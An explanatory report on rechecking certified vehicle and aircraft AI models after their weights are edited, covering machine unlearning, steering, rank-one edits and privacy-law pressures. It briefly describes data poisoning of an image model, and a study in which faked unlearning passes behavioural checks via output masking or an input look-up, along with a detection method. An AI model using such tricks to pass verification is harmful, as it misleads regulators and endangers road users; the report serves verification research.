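# Reverifying Safety-Critical AI Models After Their Weights Are Edited

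## What is weight editing, and why does it put a certificate in question?

Weight editing means directly changing some of the numbers, called weights, inside a trained neural network without retraining it from the start. Engineers do it to remove the influence of particular training data, change a behaviour or correct a fault. This creates a particular problem in cars and aircraft, because an authority, or the maker acting under an authority's rules, has already accepted the model based on tests of the old weights.

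### Weights and the models that use them

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as the pixels of a camera image, into an output, such as the probability that a pedestrian is in view. Each of its layers multiplies the incoming numbers by the layer's weights, adds up the results and applies a simple nonlinear rule, often replacing negative values with zero. A training procedure sets the weights by adjusting them over many passes through labelled examples until the outputs match the labels closely enough.

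*When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023) gives an example of a network small enough to work through by hand, with two inputs, two outputs and twelve weights. The larger output is the network's decision. For the inputs 1 and 0, the outputs are 4 and −9; for the inputs 0 and 1, they are 1 and −2. The first output is larger both times. The weights keep it at zero or above and the second output at zero or below, so it can never be smaller. If one weight that feeds the second output is changed from −2 to 1.2, the first pair of inputs gives 4 and 3.8, and the decision stays the same. The second pair gives 1 and 1.2, and the decision changes. An engineer who rechecked only the first pair would have missed this. A working camera model has millions of weights, and no argument this simple covers all its inputs.

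Perception models interpret sensor data. In a car, they find pedestrians and other vehicles and read signs and traffic lights. Their readings can be fragile. For example, Kwiatkowska and Zhang reproduce a dashboard image in which turning one pixel green changes the reading of a traffic light from red to green. For aircraft, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) works through a visual landing guidance system and an automatic taxiing system in *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, a concept paper on what it expects of applicants. Decision models help to choose an action. One example is PYCASX, an airborne collision avoidance system that relies on neural-network compression and is the test case in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026).

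### Verification, validation and certification

Verification checks an item against its written requirements. If the detector is required to find a standing adult at 40 metres in daylight, verification means showing that it does, by test, analysis or proof. The strictest form is formal verification, which Kwiatkowska and Zhang describe as proving whether a system satisfies a given specification and producing a counterexample if it does not.

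Validation asks whether the requirements were the right ones in the first place. A detector can meet its figure for standing adults and still be unfit for a street full of children and wheelchair users, if nobody wrote a requirement about them. (Machine-learning engineers also speak of a "validation set", by which they mean data held back to tune a model. That is a different and much narrower thing.)

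Certification is an official act. Under the US aviation rules in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, an applicant submits the design, test reports and computations. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must then find that the design meets the applicable requirements and that no feature makes the aircraft unsafe for its category. Kwiatkowska and Zhang also use "certification" to mean a mathematical guarantee about a network's decisions. Such a proof can go into an application as evidence, but an authority still has to accept it.

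### Evidence belongs to one baseline

The FAA examines a particular design. The eCFR defines a "type design" to include every drawing and specification needed to specify the configuration that the applicant has shown to comply. The UK CAA's *21.A.31 Type design* is nearly identical on this point. A neighbouring US rule forbids any change to an aircraft or part after the applicant shows that it conforms and before the FAA receives it for test, unless the FAA authorises the change. The reasoning is that a test result describes the article that was tested. Engineers call the exact approved configuration of software, weights and data the baseline, and the evidence applies to that baseline.

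A model's weights are part of the certified design, just as drawings are. EASA defines training as the process of optimising a model's parameters, its weights, for a task. It also distinguishes the trained model from the "inference model" that engineers derive from it to suit the target hardware. The inference model is the version deployed in the aircraft or vehicle, so an edit to the trained model also produces a new deployed artefact. For road vehicles, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024) lists the trained model among the AI elements whose shortcomings can cause unsafe vehicle behaviour.

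After a weight is changed, the old test reports, strictly speaking, describe a different model. They still provide considerable assurance if the edited model agrees with the original on nearly every input, but it is hard to know which inputs are the exceptions. In conventional code, an engineer can often trace a changed line to the functions that use it and the requirements behind them. A changed weight can't be traced this way because it is used in the calculation for a great many otherwise unrelated inputs.

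Who has to be convinced, and when, depends on the legal system. Aviation authorities approve a design before it enters service, and so do vehicle authorities in the European Union, through type approval. In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) certifies no vehicle, according to its *New Manufacturers Handbook* (2026). Makers certify their own products, exercising "reasonable care", and must notify owners and provide a remedy if a safety defect comes to light. An older guide, NHTSA's *Recommended Best Practices for Importers of Motor Vehicles and Motor Vehicle Equipment*, defends self-certification on the grounds that it spares makers lengthy government-mandated testing and brings safety technology to market sooner. For an edited model, the difference is mainly one of timing. A maker that needs prior approval may have to persuade an authority before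 releasing the edited model, while a self-certifying maker makes that decision itself and the authority typically steps in after something has gone wrong. The engineering question is the same, but the self-certifying maker arguably needs the better answer, since nobody outside the company will check it before release.

### Why a maker would edit an approved model

Among the reasons for editing a model's weights, a demand to delete personal data has the most legal backing. Developers of driving systems film public roads, and the German automotive engineering firm IAV tells passers-by in its *Privacy Notice Camera Drives* (2025) that the cameras will unavoidably capture people and number plates. Blurring the images is a poor solution. According to the law firm Fox Rothschild's summary of its guidance, the data protection authority of Lower Saxony accepts that pixelated images would not train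 such systems properly, and says that recordings with recognisable faces or plates may count as personal data.

People in those recordings can, under certain conditions, demand erasure. CNIL's *Respect and facilitate the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2024), from the French data protection authority, extends that right to the model as well as the training set, unless the model is anonymous. CNIL wants the developer to retrain the model unless that would be disproportionate, and then to give users the updated model. The developer has one month to respond to a request and can take two more if the case is complex. Three months is a short time to retrain a safety-critical model and repeat its tests, which is one reason for the interest in faster methods. Regulators can also act on their own initiative. EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024* (2024), from the board that brings together Europe's data protection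 authorities, says that if a developer has processed data unlawfully, an authority may order the erasure of part of the dataset or, where that is not possible and the measure is proportionate, of the whole dataset or the model itself.

None of this requires an edit in every case. CNIL's *AI and GDPR* says that cost or technical impossibility may justify refusing a request. The EDPB considers that European data protection law does not apply to a model's operation if that operation involves no personal data, although the developer cannot simply assert that the model is anonymous. A pedestrian detector outputs positions, and it is far from clear that its weights retain anything about an identifiable person, so its maker might reasonably argue that deleting the images from its archive is enough. Editing is also not a ready-made remedy. CNIL regards unlearning, the removal of chosen data's influence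 from a model, as a promising research field, and says that developers generally cannot identify the weights that correspond to one person, because each example's contribution is spread through the model.

*Verifying Machine Unlearning with Explainable AI* (2024) describes a related scenario, in which a model counts people, bicycles, motorcycles and vehicles in thermal images. A regulator might object to the counting of people, and the developer would then remove that ability entirely, either by training a new model on relabelled data or by modifying the old one. The maker of a pedestrian detector has a harder task, because it must remove the influence of certain images of people without removing the model's ability to detect people.

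Bad training data is a second reason to edit weights. Annotators mislabel images, and an attacker may corrupt data on purpose, which is called poisoning. EASA gives the example of an attacker who uses a large number of false labels to teach an image recognition model to mistake helicopters for another kind of aircraft. If the maker discovers the problem only after approval, the faulty examples have already shaped the weights, so cleaning the dataset doesn't fix the vehicles on the road.

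A fault may also emerge in the model itself after deployment. Crash reports might show, for example, that a detector misses people pushing bicycles. A maker with a duty to remedy the defect will want the smallest and fastest correction that works. In *Provably Safe Model Updates*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) list newly discovered vulnerabilities, shifts in the data and changing requirements among the pressures for continual updates. They also warn that even a benign parameter change can cause catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses an old skill while learning a new one.

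Leaving an approved model unchanged is not always the cautious choice, because the rules can change and make the evidence for its safety out of date. For example, a city might close certain lanes to automated vehicles. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (2026) studies an abstract version of this problem. It starts with a neural-network controller and a mathematical proof that the system never enters a set of unsafe states. After deployment, a new unsafe region appears in the environment that does not overlap with the old one. Safety then fails because training never taught the controller to avoid the new region and the proof never covered it. The paper proposes a one-time repair that later runs can reuse.

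### Editing, retraining, fine-tuning and learning in service

Full retraining means training a new model from scratch on corrected data. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (Xue, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses it as the standard for judging unlearning. The data to be removed is called the forget set, and the rest of the original training data is the retain set. Unlearning is exact if the resulting model is statistically indistinguishable from one that the same training procedure would have produced from the retain set alone. Xue and colleagues note that retraining is the most direct way to achieve this, but that it takes a lot of computation.

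Retraining also requires reverification. Training involves chance, so a retrained network will usually differ from the approved one in nearly every weight. Editing costs less, and it appeals to makers of certified equipment because they hope a smaller change will keep more of the old evidence valid. The toy network above gives reason for caution, because changing one weight in twelve broke a property that had held for every input.

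Fine-tuning continues ordinary training from the existing weights, typically on a modest set of new examples. It overlaps with editing, because some unlearning methods are themselves short runs of further training. For certification, the label matters less than the fact that engineers produce the new weights away from the vehicle and can examine them before release. EASA uses the term online learning for models that continuously update their parameters with data acquired during operation, and offline learning for models that the developer freezes at the end of development. Engineers can compare a frozen model before and after an edit, but online learning changes the baseline during flight.

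### A detector that must forget 2,000 images

In a hypothetical case, a car maker's automatic emergency braking depends on a camera-based pedestrian detector. An authority has approved the vehicle type with the detector's weights frozen, based on track tests, recorded road footage and simulation. A year later, the maker learns that it had no lawful basis for filming the people in 2,000 of the training images and must remove the influence of those images, called the forget set, from the model. The images all come from one winter's camera drives in a single town, so they contain a disproportionate number of people in dark coats at dusk.

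The maker would rather not retrain, so its engineers edit the weights. They run the usual test set and find the same average score as before, to the first decimal place. But an unchanged average can hide negative flips, which here are pedestrians the old model detected and the new one misses, if gains elsewhere offset them. Dusk is the obvious place to look for these misses, but they may also occur in other conditions. The maker must also show that the edit removed the influence of the 2,000 images. This is separate from showing that the car still brakes for pedestrians, and evidence for one may not be evidence for the other.

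The example has to be hypothetical because the regulations, guidance and research used here document no weight edit to a certified model in service. The rules for learned components are also new. EASA says its concept paper is not yet definitive guidance, and it will at first accept no models trained on labelled data at the two highest levels of design assurance. It opened consultation on its first regulatory proposal on AI only in November 2025, as AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported. ISO already lists its 2024 road-vehicle document as due for revision. The existing rules on changes to approved products, and experiments on uncertified models, are therefore the only basis for working out what evidence the maker must provide.

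## What do unlearning and steering edits change inside a model?

Neural networks do most of their arithmetic in linear layers, which output Wh + b, where h is the list of incoming numbers, W is the matrix of weights and b is a second list called the bias. An edit adds ΔW to W, Δb to b, or both, and so shifts the output by ΔWh + Δb. *Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula to describe the fine-tuning and steering of language models in one framework. The formula also helps anyone rechecking an edited model, because it separates a shift that is the same for every input (Δb) from one that depends on the input and is zero for some inputs (ΔWh).

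Unlearning methods use training data to calculate the weight changes, and they usually alter weights throughout the network. Steering and rank-one edits start from a behaviour, or from one input and its desired output, and may alter only a single layer.

### Retraining part of the model

*Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) presents SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated) training, a way to retrain on the retain set with less computation. Engineers randomly divide the training data into shards and train a separate model on each, with no exchange between the models. Within each shard, they add the data slice by slice, saving the weights before each new slice. In use, every model processes the input and a majority vote determines the answer. To delete an example, engineers go back to the weights saved before its slice was added and continue training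 without the example. The models for the other shards do not change.

With S shards and R slices, the best-case speed-up for one deletion is (R + 1)S/2, or 510 times for 20 shards of 50 slices. For several deletions, Bourtoule and colleagues report much smaller speed-ups of 4.63 times for 8 deletions from a set of shopping records and 1.36 times for 39 deletions from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Splitting the ImageNet data also lowered accuracy by 19.45 percentage points, because each model learned from so little data. Starting from an already trained network reduced that drop to about 2 points.

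The hypothetical car maker with 2,000 images to remove would gain little from SISA. If the images were scattered at random over 1,000 slices, each slice would hold two on average, and about 17 of the 20 shards would have to restart from their first slice. Bourtoule and colleagues describe a variant that groups the data most likely to be deleted, which would work well if the maker had put that winter's drives in one shard. But the maker would have had to foresee the problem before training, and a maker that trained its approved detector in the ordinary way can't use SISA at all.

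Where it applies, SISA guarantees exact unlearning. This guarantee comes from the training procedure, and nobody can confirm it by inspecting the finished weights, which vary by chance between training runs. Confirming it therefore requires a trustworthy record of how the maker trained the model. *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021) shows that the standard guarantee covers only deletion requests that do not depend on the models already released. SISA is still used in vision. *Machine Unlearning for Class Removal through SISA-based Deep Neural Network Architectures* (2026) applies variants of it to remove a whole class from image classifiers.

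### The Newton step and certified removal

A second approach from 2019 calculates where retraining would have ended up. At the end of training, the gradients of the loss (the slopes that show how each example's error varies with the weights) add up to zero. Without one example they no longer do, so the best weights for the remaining data lie some distance away. Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, estimate the new position with one step of Newton's method:

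w⁻ = w* + H⁻¹Δ

Here w* is the trained weights, Δ is the gradient of the loss on the removed example (including its share of any penalty on large weights), and H is the curvature of the loss on the remaining data. Statisticians call the step H⁻¹Δ the example's influence function.

A model with a single weight shows how this works. Fitting one number to the data 2, 4 and 9 by least squares gives their mean, 5. To remove the 9, we divide its gradient, 5 − 9 = −4, by the curvature, which is 2 because two examples remain. The resulting step of −2 moves the weight to 3, the mean of 2 and 4. The answer is exact because the loss is quadratic, but for other losses a small error remains.

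Guo and colleagues explain why even a tiny error matters for privacy. Suppose that only one training example used a certain feature. A model trained without it would give that feature a weight of exactly zero, so a leftover weight of 0.001 reveals that the example was once there. Their remedy is to add a random term to the loss before the original training, large enough to mask the leftover error. The method then satisfies *certified removal*. For every set T of possible models,

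e^(−ε) ≤ P(edited model in T) / P(retrained model in T) ≤ e^ε

With ε = 1, no outcome is more than about 2.7 times as likely under one procedure as under the other. A looser version allows a small probability δ that the bound fails.

Each deletion uses up part of a fixed error budget, and engineers must retrain the model when the budget runs out. For a scene classifier, Guo and colleagues accepted a drop in accuracy from 88.6% to 83.3% to allow more than 10,000 deletions. Large batches use up the budget quickly because the worst-case error bound grows with the square of the batch size. Removing 2,000 images at once makes the bound roughly four million times the bound for one image, compared with 2,000 times if engineers remove them one at a time.

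The proof requires a convex loss (one shaped like a single bowl), which deep networks do not have. Guo and colleagues therefore edit only a final linear layer on top of a feature extractor, the part of the network that turns pixels into useful measurements. They train that extractor on public data or with its own privacy noise. If the car maker's extractor also learned from the 2,000 images, certified removal from the last layer leaves their influence in every layer below it.

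*Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings* (2025) tightens the conditions further, finding that even one deletion takes at least two Newton steps when the model has very many parameters relative to the data. *Certified Per-Instance Unlearning Using Individual Sensitivity Bounds* (2026) repeats the warning that a Newton step certifies nothing without the added noise and a bound on the leftover gradient.

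### Certificates for whole networks

Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, do without the convex loss. Their method also works on a network that its maker trained in the ordinary way. It treats all the weights as one long vector and shortens that vector if it exceeds a length C₀. Then it fine-tunes for T steps on the retain set alone. At each step it limits the gradient to a length C₁, moves the weights at learning rate γ and adds random noise to every weight. The noise must have a variance of

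σ² = 9 log(1/δ) (C₀ + C₁γT)² / (ε²T)

Halving ε, which makes the guarantee stricter, quadruples the variance. Intuitively, repeated noise gradually erases whatever the starting weights encoded from the forget set, while fine-tuning on the retain set restores the model's skill.

The guarantee mainly compares the edited model with a retrained model that has gone through the same noisy procedure. It does not measure how well either one performs. A procedure that overwrote every weight with random numbers would meet the definition perfectly, but the resulting detector would be useless. The method also changes every weight, so there is no obvious reason to keep any of the old test results.

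Adding noise usually reduces accuracy. *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning* (2026) limits this loss by adding noise to the weights one block at a time, with a privacy analysis that adds up over the blocks. According to *SoK* (2026), a survey of the field, certificates for deep networks typically rely on noisy fine-tuning, though approximations to the Newton step are also used. All these proofs assume exact arithmetic. *From Mathematical to Executable Certificates for Machine Unlearning* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the rounded numbers in the deployed model need a separate check.

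### Forgetting without a certificate

Xue and colleagues distinguish methods meant to produce weights close to those of a retrained model from methods meant only to produce similar behaviour on the data concerned. Many of the second kind are quick and easy to apply to an existing network, but they come without a proof.

Gradient ascent is the simplest. Ordinary training moves the weights so as to lower the loss, and gradient ascent moves them the other way on the forget set:

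θ ← θ + η∇L(forget set)

Here θ stands for all the model's weights and η for the step size. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) lists catastrophic collapse among the limitations of gradient ascent, since the reversed gradient also disrupts unrelated abilities. Engineers therefore add a penalty that keeps the model's outputs on the retain set close to the original ones, or change only the weights most involved in the forget set. A related method trains the model on the forget set with random wrong labels.

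Both are poorly suited to a pedestrian detector. The 2,000 images correctly label people the detector should find, so raising the loss on them trains the network to miss people in those scenes. A model retrained without the images would probably still detect most of the people in them, because it would have learned from many similar pictures. An engineer who pushes the score on the forget set as low as possible therefore goes well beyond the legal aim and creates a safety problem.

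Damping is more selective. Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup (2023), in *Fast Machine Unlearning Without Retraining Through Selective Synaptic Dampening*, first measure how important each weight is, using the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix. In practice this is the average squared gradient of the model's log-probability with respect to that weight, so a weight scores highly if small changes to it alter the predictions a lot. They calculate one score on the whole training set, D, and another on the forget set, F. If a weight's F exceeds α times its D, they multiply the weight by

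β = min(pD/F, 1)

where α and p are constants that the engineer picks. With α = 10 and p = 1, a weight that is 20 times as important to the forget set shrinks to a twentieth of its value, and one that is 9 times as important stays untouched.

The maker can compute the D scores once, after training, and doesn't need to keep the training set afterward. In *Loss-Free Machine Unlearning*, Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup (2024) also remove the need for labels by measuring how sensitive the size of the output is to each weight. They tested both versions on image classifiers. An older method that added noise in proportion to importance was 50 to 250 times slower than damping.

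Damping is based on the idea that recognising the shape of a person relies on widely shared weights, while recognising a particular individual relies on specialised ones. The car maker wants that separation, but a disproportionate number of the images in its forget set show dark coats at dusk. Weights that help the model recognise anyone in those conditions may therefore also score as specialised, and damping would weaken them.

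### Adding and subtracting a task vector

Steering edits start from a behaviour. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, introduced one of the simplest. Fine-tune a copy of the model on some task, then subtract the old weights from the new ones. The difference, τ, is the task vector, and the edited model has the weights

θ_new = θ + λτ

A positive λ strengthens the behaviour and a negative λ weakens it. For example, to make a classifier worse at reading house numbers, an engineer trains a copy to read them better, then moves the original's weights in the opposite direction. Ilharco and colleagues did this with CLIP, a family of image models that match pictures to text, on eight tasks, including recognising German traffic signs. In the largest model, this reduced accuracy far more on the targeted tasks than on ImageNet, the control.

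The edit changes every weight that fine-tuning changed, which may be nearly all of them. *Efficient Model Editing with Task-Localized Sparse Fine-tuning* (2025) instead fine-tunes only a sparse subset of the weights in CLIP's vision models. In its tests of subtraction, the edited model must keep at least 95% of its performance on the control task. That threshold is sensible for comparing methods, but under it an edit could remove 5% of a braking system's performance and still count as a success.

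Doubling λ need not double the effect, because the network is nonlinear even though the formula is linear. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that subtracting too much can damage general abilities and that the effect may vary across demographic groups. This variation matters for any edit to a system that detects people.

### Removing a direction

Researchers often find that a concept corresponds roughly to a direction in a layer's activations, the numbers the layer outputs for a given input. Projection removes that direction from the weights. If r is a vector of length one pointing along it, the edit is

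W′ = W − rrᵀW and b′ = b − rrᵀb

In Xu and colleagues' notation, this is a change of ΔW = −rrᵀW, with a matching change to the bias. The edited layer's output has no component along r for any input. For example, if r = (0.6, 0.8) and the old layer's output was (3, 2), the component along r has length 3 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.8 = 3.4. Subtracting 3.4r leaves (0.96, −0.72). An output at right angles to r would stay the same.

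This guarantee covers only one layer. Many modern networks add each layer's output to a running sum, and any other layer can add the direction back, so the engineer has to project every matrix that writes to the sum. Projection also destroys information, because it makes outputs that differed only along r identical, and nobody can recover the old matrix from the new one.

*Steering Large Language Models using Conceptors* (2024) describes a related but milder method that multiplies the activations by a matrix C and a scaling factor. When the activations come straight from a linear layer, an engineer can fold C into the weights, because C(Wh + b) equals (CW)h + Cb.

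### Adding a vector, and when that is only a new bias

Activation steering leaves the stored weights unchanged and adds a vector to the model's activations while it runs. *From Weights to Activations* (2026) describes the usual steps, which are to choose a concept, calculate its direction and add the corresponding vector at selected layers. The early method, from 2023, took the difference in activations between two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". Its successor averages the difference over many examples. An engineer could do the same for a model that processes camera images by comparing its activations on pictures of people in dark and light coats.

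Adding the vector v at strength m changes the layer's output to Wh + b + mv. Xu and colleagues point out that this is the same as replacing the bias b with b + mv. This holds if v and m are the same for every input and the vector is added wherever the layer runs. The engineer can then store the new bias in the model file and needs no extra code. If the software adds the vector only at certain positions in a sequence, or varies m with the situation, no single bias will reproduce the effect.

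Some steering methods use a shift that depends on the activations themselves. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (Adila, Cooper et al., 2026) compares these methods with fine-tuning. For small changes, the two largely agree if the steering acts late enough in the layer. They differ in what they can do to a block that adds its own result F(x) to its input x. Steering after the addition can double the sum to 2x + 2F(x). Fine-tuning the output weights of F can change only the F(x) term, so it can't double x unless F can itself reproduce x. This kind of steering adds an operation to the software, so an assessor who compared only the weight files would miss it.

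### Steering robots

Vision-language-action models take camera images and a written instruction and output movements for a robot. Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) steer two of these models, OpenVLA and π0-FAST, in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*. Part of each layer computes a weighted sum, f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + …, in which the vectors w are fixed and the activations f depend on the input. To steer a model towards a concept such as "fast", they match each w to the words whose scores it raises most, select the vectors linked to that concept, and hold their activations at a constant α.

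They present this as an intervention at run time, without fine-tuning, but a weight edit would produce the same function. The terms they hold constant add up to a fixed vector, α times the sum of the chosen w's, so an engineer could set those rows of the weight matrix to zero and add that vector to the bias. The robot would behave the same way whether its maker described the change as a driving-style setting or as a weight edit.

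In ten simulated handling tasks, OpenVLA's hand moved 27.73% further on average with the "fast" groups than with the "slow" groups. A group linked to "up" had nearly as much effect in the late layers alone as in all layers, and very little in the early ones. The researchers also fine-tuned π0-FAST on 75 demonstrations of one task and 120 of another. They then used it to carry soft toys with a real UR5 arm and tried to steer the speed and height of the movement.

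Later research has moved towards measuring and correcting the effect of steering. *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) finds that linear readouts can recover a robot's state and actions from the model's activations, and uses this to observe and adjust the robot's behaviour. *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) replaces the fixed steering strength with a controller that adapts it during the movement. This may steer better, but a fixed bias can't reproduce the controller's effect, and the controller is a new component that needs its own verification. Steering can also target the wrong part of the model. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026), probes could still decode what the model was referring to in over 99% of cases, which placed the problem later in the model, in the part that produces actions.

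### The rank-one edit

A rank-one edit changes what a layer outputs for one chosen input. The best-known version is ROME, which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, built to change single facts in language models, for example to move the Space Needle to Paris. They treat a weight matrix as a store that returns a value v for a key k. The key is the layer's input when the model processes the subject, averaged over a set of short texts. An optimisation then finds a value that makes the model give the new answer while disturbing other statements about the subject as little as possible. The edit itself is a formula:

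W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, with Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

The matrix C, which Meng and colleagues estimated from Wikipedia text, summarises the inputs the layer usually receives. The formula makes the layer output exactly v for the key k while keeping the total change in its outputs on ordinary inputs as small as possible. It applies to fully connected layers. For convolutional networks, which are common in camera perception, earlier researchers made the same kind of edit by numerical optimisation.

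The simplest case can be worked out by hand. Let W be the 2×2 identity matrix, with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), so that the layer returns its input unchanged. The larger coordinate decides the class. Let C also be the identity matrix. The target input is (1, 0) and the desired output is (1, 1).

- The old output for the target is (1, 0), so the missing part, v − Wk, is (0, 1).
- The divisor is 1, and the update is a matrix with rows (0, 0) and (1, 0).
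- The edited matrix has rows (1, 0) and (1, 1), and it turns (1, 0) into (1, 1), as intended.

The edit also affects inputs that nobody targeted, such as (0.6, 0.5). The old layer returned this input unchanged, with the first coordinate larger. The edited layer returns (0.6, 1.1), which flips the class. The output stays the same for inputs at right angles to the target, such as (0, 1). For all other inputs, the output shifts in proportion to the input's overlap with the target.

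The edit changes only one of the layer's four weights, but it affects many inputs besides the target. The edited layer turns any input (x₁, x₂) into (x₁, x₁ + x₂), so the second output is larger whenever both coordinates are positive. The model now assigns every such input that used to be in the first class to the second, while the target itself has only reached a tie between the two classes.

A realistic C protects common inputs but can let the edit change the outputs for others. Suppose that nearly all the inputs in the sample resemble (0.6, 0.5). The formula then leaves the output for that input almost unchanged, and the edited matrix approaches one with rows (1, 0) and (1, −0.2). The input (0, 1), which the first version left alone, now gives (0, −0.2), and its class flips instead. This two-dimensional example exaggerates the problem, since a real layer has many more dimensions in which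 to separate inputs. Still, the sample used to compute C may include very few of the rare driving situations that matter most.

ROME guarantees only the output of one layer for one key. Provable repair methods go further and prove that the network's final output is correct for specified inputs. Rank-one edits like ROME's leave a clear trace, because every row of the update is a multiple of the same vector. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) uses this property to identify the edited layers.

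### What each method touches, needs and guarantees

A maker can reverse any edit if it keeps a full copy of the old model, which is good practice when the edit corrects a fault. Keeping a copy is awkward when the edit is meant to erase personal data, because the copy still contains the influence that the maker had to remove. Storing a task vector or a list of damping factors raises the same problem. The Newton step, gradient ascent and damping all need the forget set at the moment of the edit, so a maker that first deletes the images from its archive can no longer use these methods.

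| Method | Weights changed | Data needed | Reversible without a full copy of the old model? | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SISA | All weights in the models for the affected shards | Remaining data in those shards; saved weights | No | Exact unlearning, if the maker trained this way from the start |
| Newton step with noise | A linear model or final linear layer | Forget set; curvature of the loss on the retain set | Yes, if the maker stores the step | Certified removal for convex losses, if the original training included the noise |
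| Noisy fine-tuning | All | Retain set | No | Statistical bound on what remains of the forget set; none on accuracy |
| Gradient ascent | All, or a chosen subset | Forget set; usually retain data to limit damage | No | None |
| Damping | Those much more important to the forget set than to the data overall | Forget set; stored importance scores | Yes, if the maker stores the factors | None |
| Task vector | All that fine-tuning moved | Examples of the behaviour; held-out data to choose λ | Yes, by subtracting λτ | None |
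| Projection | Each matrix and bias that the engineer projects | Examples that reveal the direction | No | The edited layer has no output along r |
| Constant activation vector | One bias per chosen layer | Contrasting examples | Yes, by subtracting mv | A known shift in the layer's output; none on behaviour |
| ROME | One matrix | The subject and new answer; a sample of ordinary inputs | Yes, by subtracting the update | The edited layer gives v for k; none for other inputs |

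## Do edits achieve their aim, and what else do they change?

Most of the guarantees in the table above cover one layer's output or the statistics of the weights. None covers the behaviour of a whole detector on the road, so engineers have to test what an edit has done. In published experiments, edits usually lower the score on the targeted data as intended. But a low score is weak evidence that the data's influence is gone, and the damage to the rest of the model ranges from a fraction of a percentage point to complete failure.

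### How to check that a model has forgotten

Xue and colleagues divide the available checks into behavioural and parametric ones. Behavioural checks examine the edited model's outputs. The simplest measures accuracy on the forget set. Membership inference tries to determine from the outputs whether the model was trained on a given image. Models tend to be more confident about images they were trained on, so after successful unlearning, confidence on the forget set should be similar to confidence on images that were never in the training data. Parametric checks examine the weights, or quantities calculated from them. They include the statistical certificates for noisy fine-tuning, and replaying a record of the training steps to confirm that it produces the released weights.

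Xue and colleagues cite a demonstration that the same model can pass one criterion and fail another. The score on the forget set is one source of confusion, because zero is often the wrong target. The proper reference is a model retrained without the data. *Decoupled Distillation to Erase* (2025) compares the two targets for segmentation, in which a model assigns a class to every pixel of an image. After retraining without dogs, the model labelled some dogs as cats or cows. An edit that made the model label every dog as background would also score zero on dogs, but the difference matters for driving, because a car should brake for a cow and may drive through background.

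Compared with the reference, an edit can remove too little or too much. *Class Unlearning via Depth-Aware Removal of Forget-Specific Directions* (2026) shows two photographs from a segmentation test in which the class to forget was "human". Several methods left traces of the people, while others distorted the regions around them. In tests on three-dimensional medical scans, *To forget is to preserve* (2026) finds that the length of the unlearning run was critical. Most methods got worse with longer training, and one kept its performance on the retain set while severely over-forgetting the rest.

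Forgetting the car maker's 2,000 images is harder to verify than forgetting a whole class. A detector retrained without them would still find most of the people in them, so the correct score on the forget set is only slightly below the old one, which leaves an auditor very little to measure. Stronger membership tests help to some extent. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) bases one on how retrained models handle forgotten classes, and the test exposes weaknesses in existing unlearning methods.

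### Outputs can look unlearned when the model is unchanged

Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, showed that a provider can satisfy behavioural checks without unlearning anything. They tested two methods on image classifiers trained on small photographs (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100) and faces (FaceScrub). For requests to remove a whole class, they froze every layer except the last and trained that layer to give nearly random answers on the class. For requests to remove individual images, they left all the weights alone and added a look-up. When the software received one of those images, it returned the answer for a different image, from the same class but not in the training data.

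These models then went through three published checks, based on accuracy, membership inference and the difference between old and new outputs. The fakes passed 97.0% of the time for classes and 97.7% for individual images. The lowest pass rate for any combination of check and dataset was 94.2%.

An unlearning method that mainly changes a model's last layer can mask knowledge without removing it, even if the maker meant to remove it. *Practical Continual Forgetting for Pre-trained Vision Models* (2025) describes a simple test for this. After editing a face recognition model to forget some people, the researchers froze everything below the output layer and retrained that layer on all the people. Accuracy on the forgotten people returned to about 70% where the edit had only masked the outputs. It reached only about 17% with the researchers' own method, GS-LoRA++, which adds small updates to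 a few blocks deeper in the network.

Zhou and colleagues propose comparing the activations inside the original and edited models. Their check measures four things for each image:

- which units respond most strongly;
- the direction of the whole list of activations;
- which reference images are its nearest neighbours;
- how close it lies to other images of its class.

The check takes the same measurements on an equal number of retained images, so that a general drift of the model doesn't count as forgetting. An edit passes if at least two of the four measures changed more on the forget set than chance would explain. The check passed 98.9% of genuine class removals and 94.9% of genuine removals of individual images, and rejected more than 99% of the fakes.

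The experiment counted every completed run of a recognised method as genuine, including damping, which has no guarantee. A pass therefore shows that the model's internals changed as these methods change them, not that the data's influence is gone. When Zhou and colleagues carried out only 75% of a request on CIFAR-10, the check still passed the result 84.2% of the time for classes and 64.7% for individual images. If the car maker's tool skipped 500 of the 2,000 images, a check with the 64.7% pass rate would probably miss the error. The check also requires the original model, which the maker may be legally required to delete.

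### A certificate must hold for the stored numbers

Certified methods avoid some of these problems because they rely on a proof about the procedure. Rounding can still break the guarantee, so Zhao and colleagues introduced ExecCert, which checks the actual file a maker is about to release.

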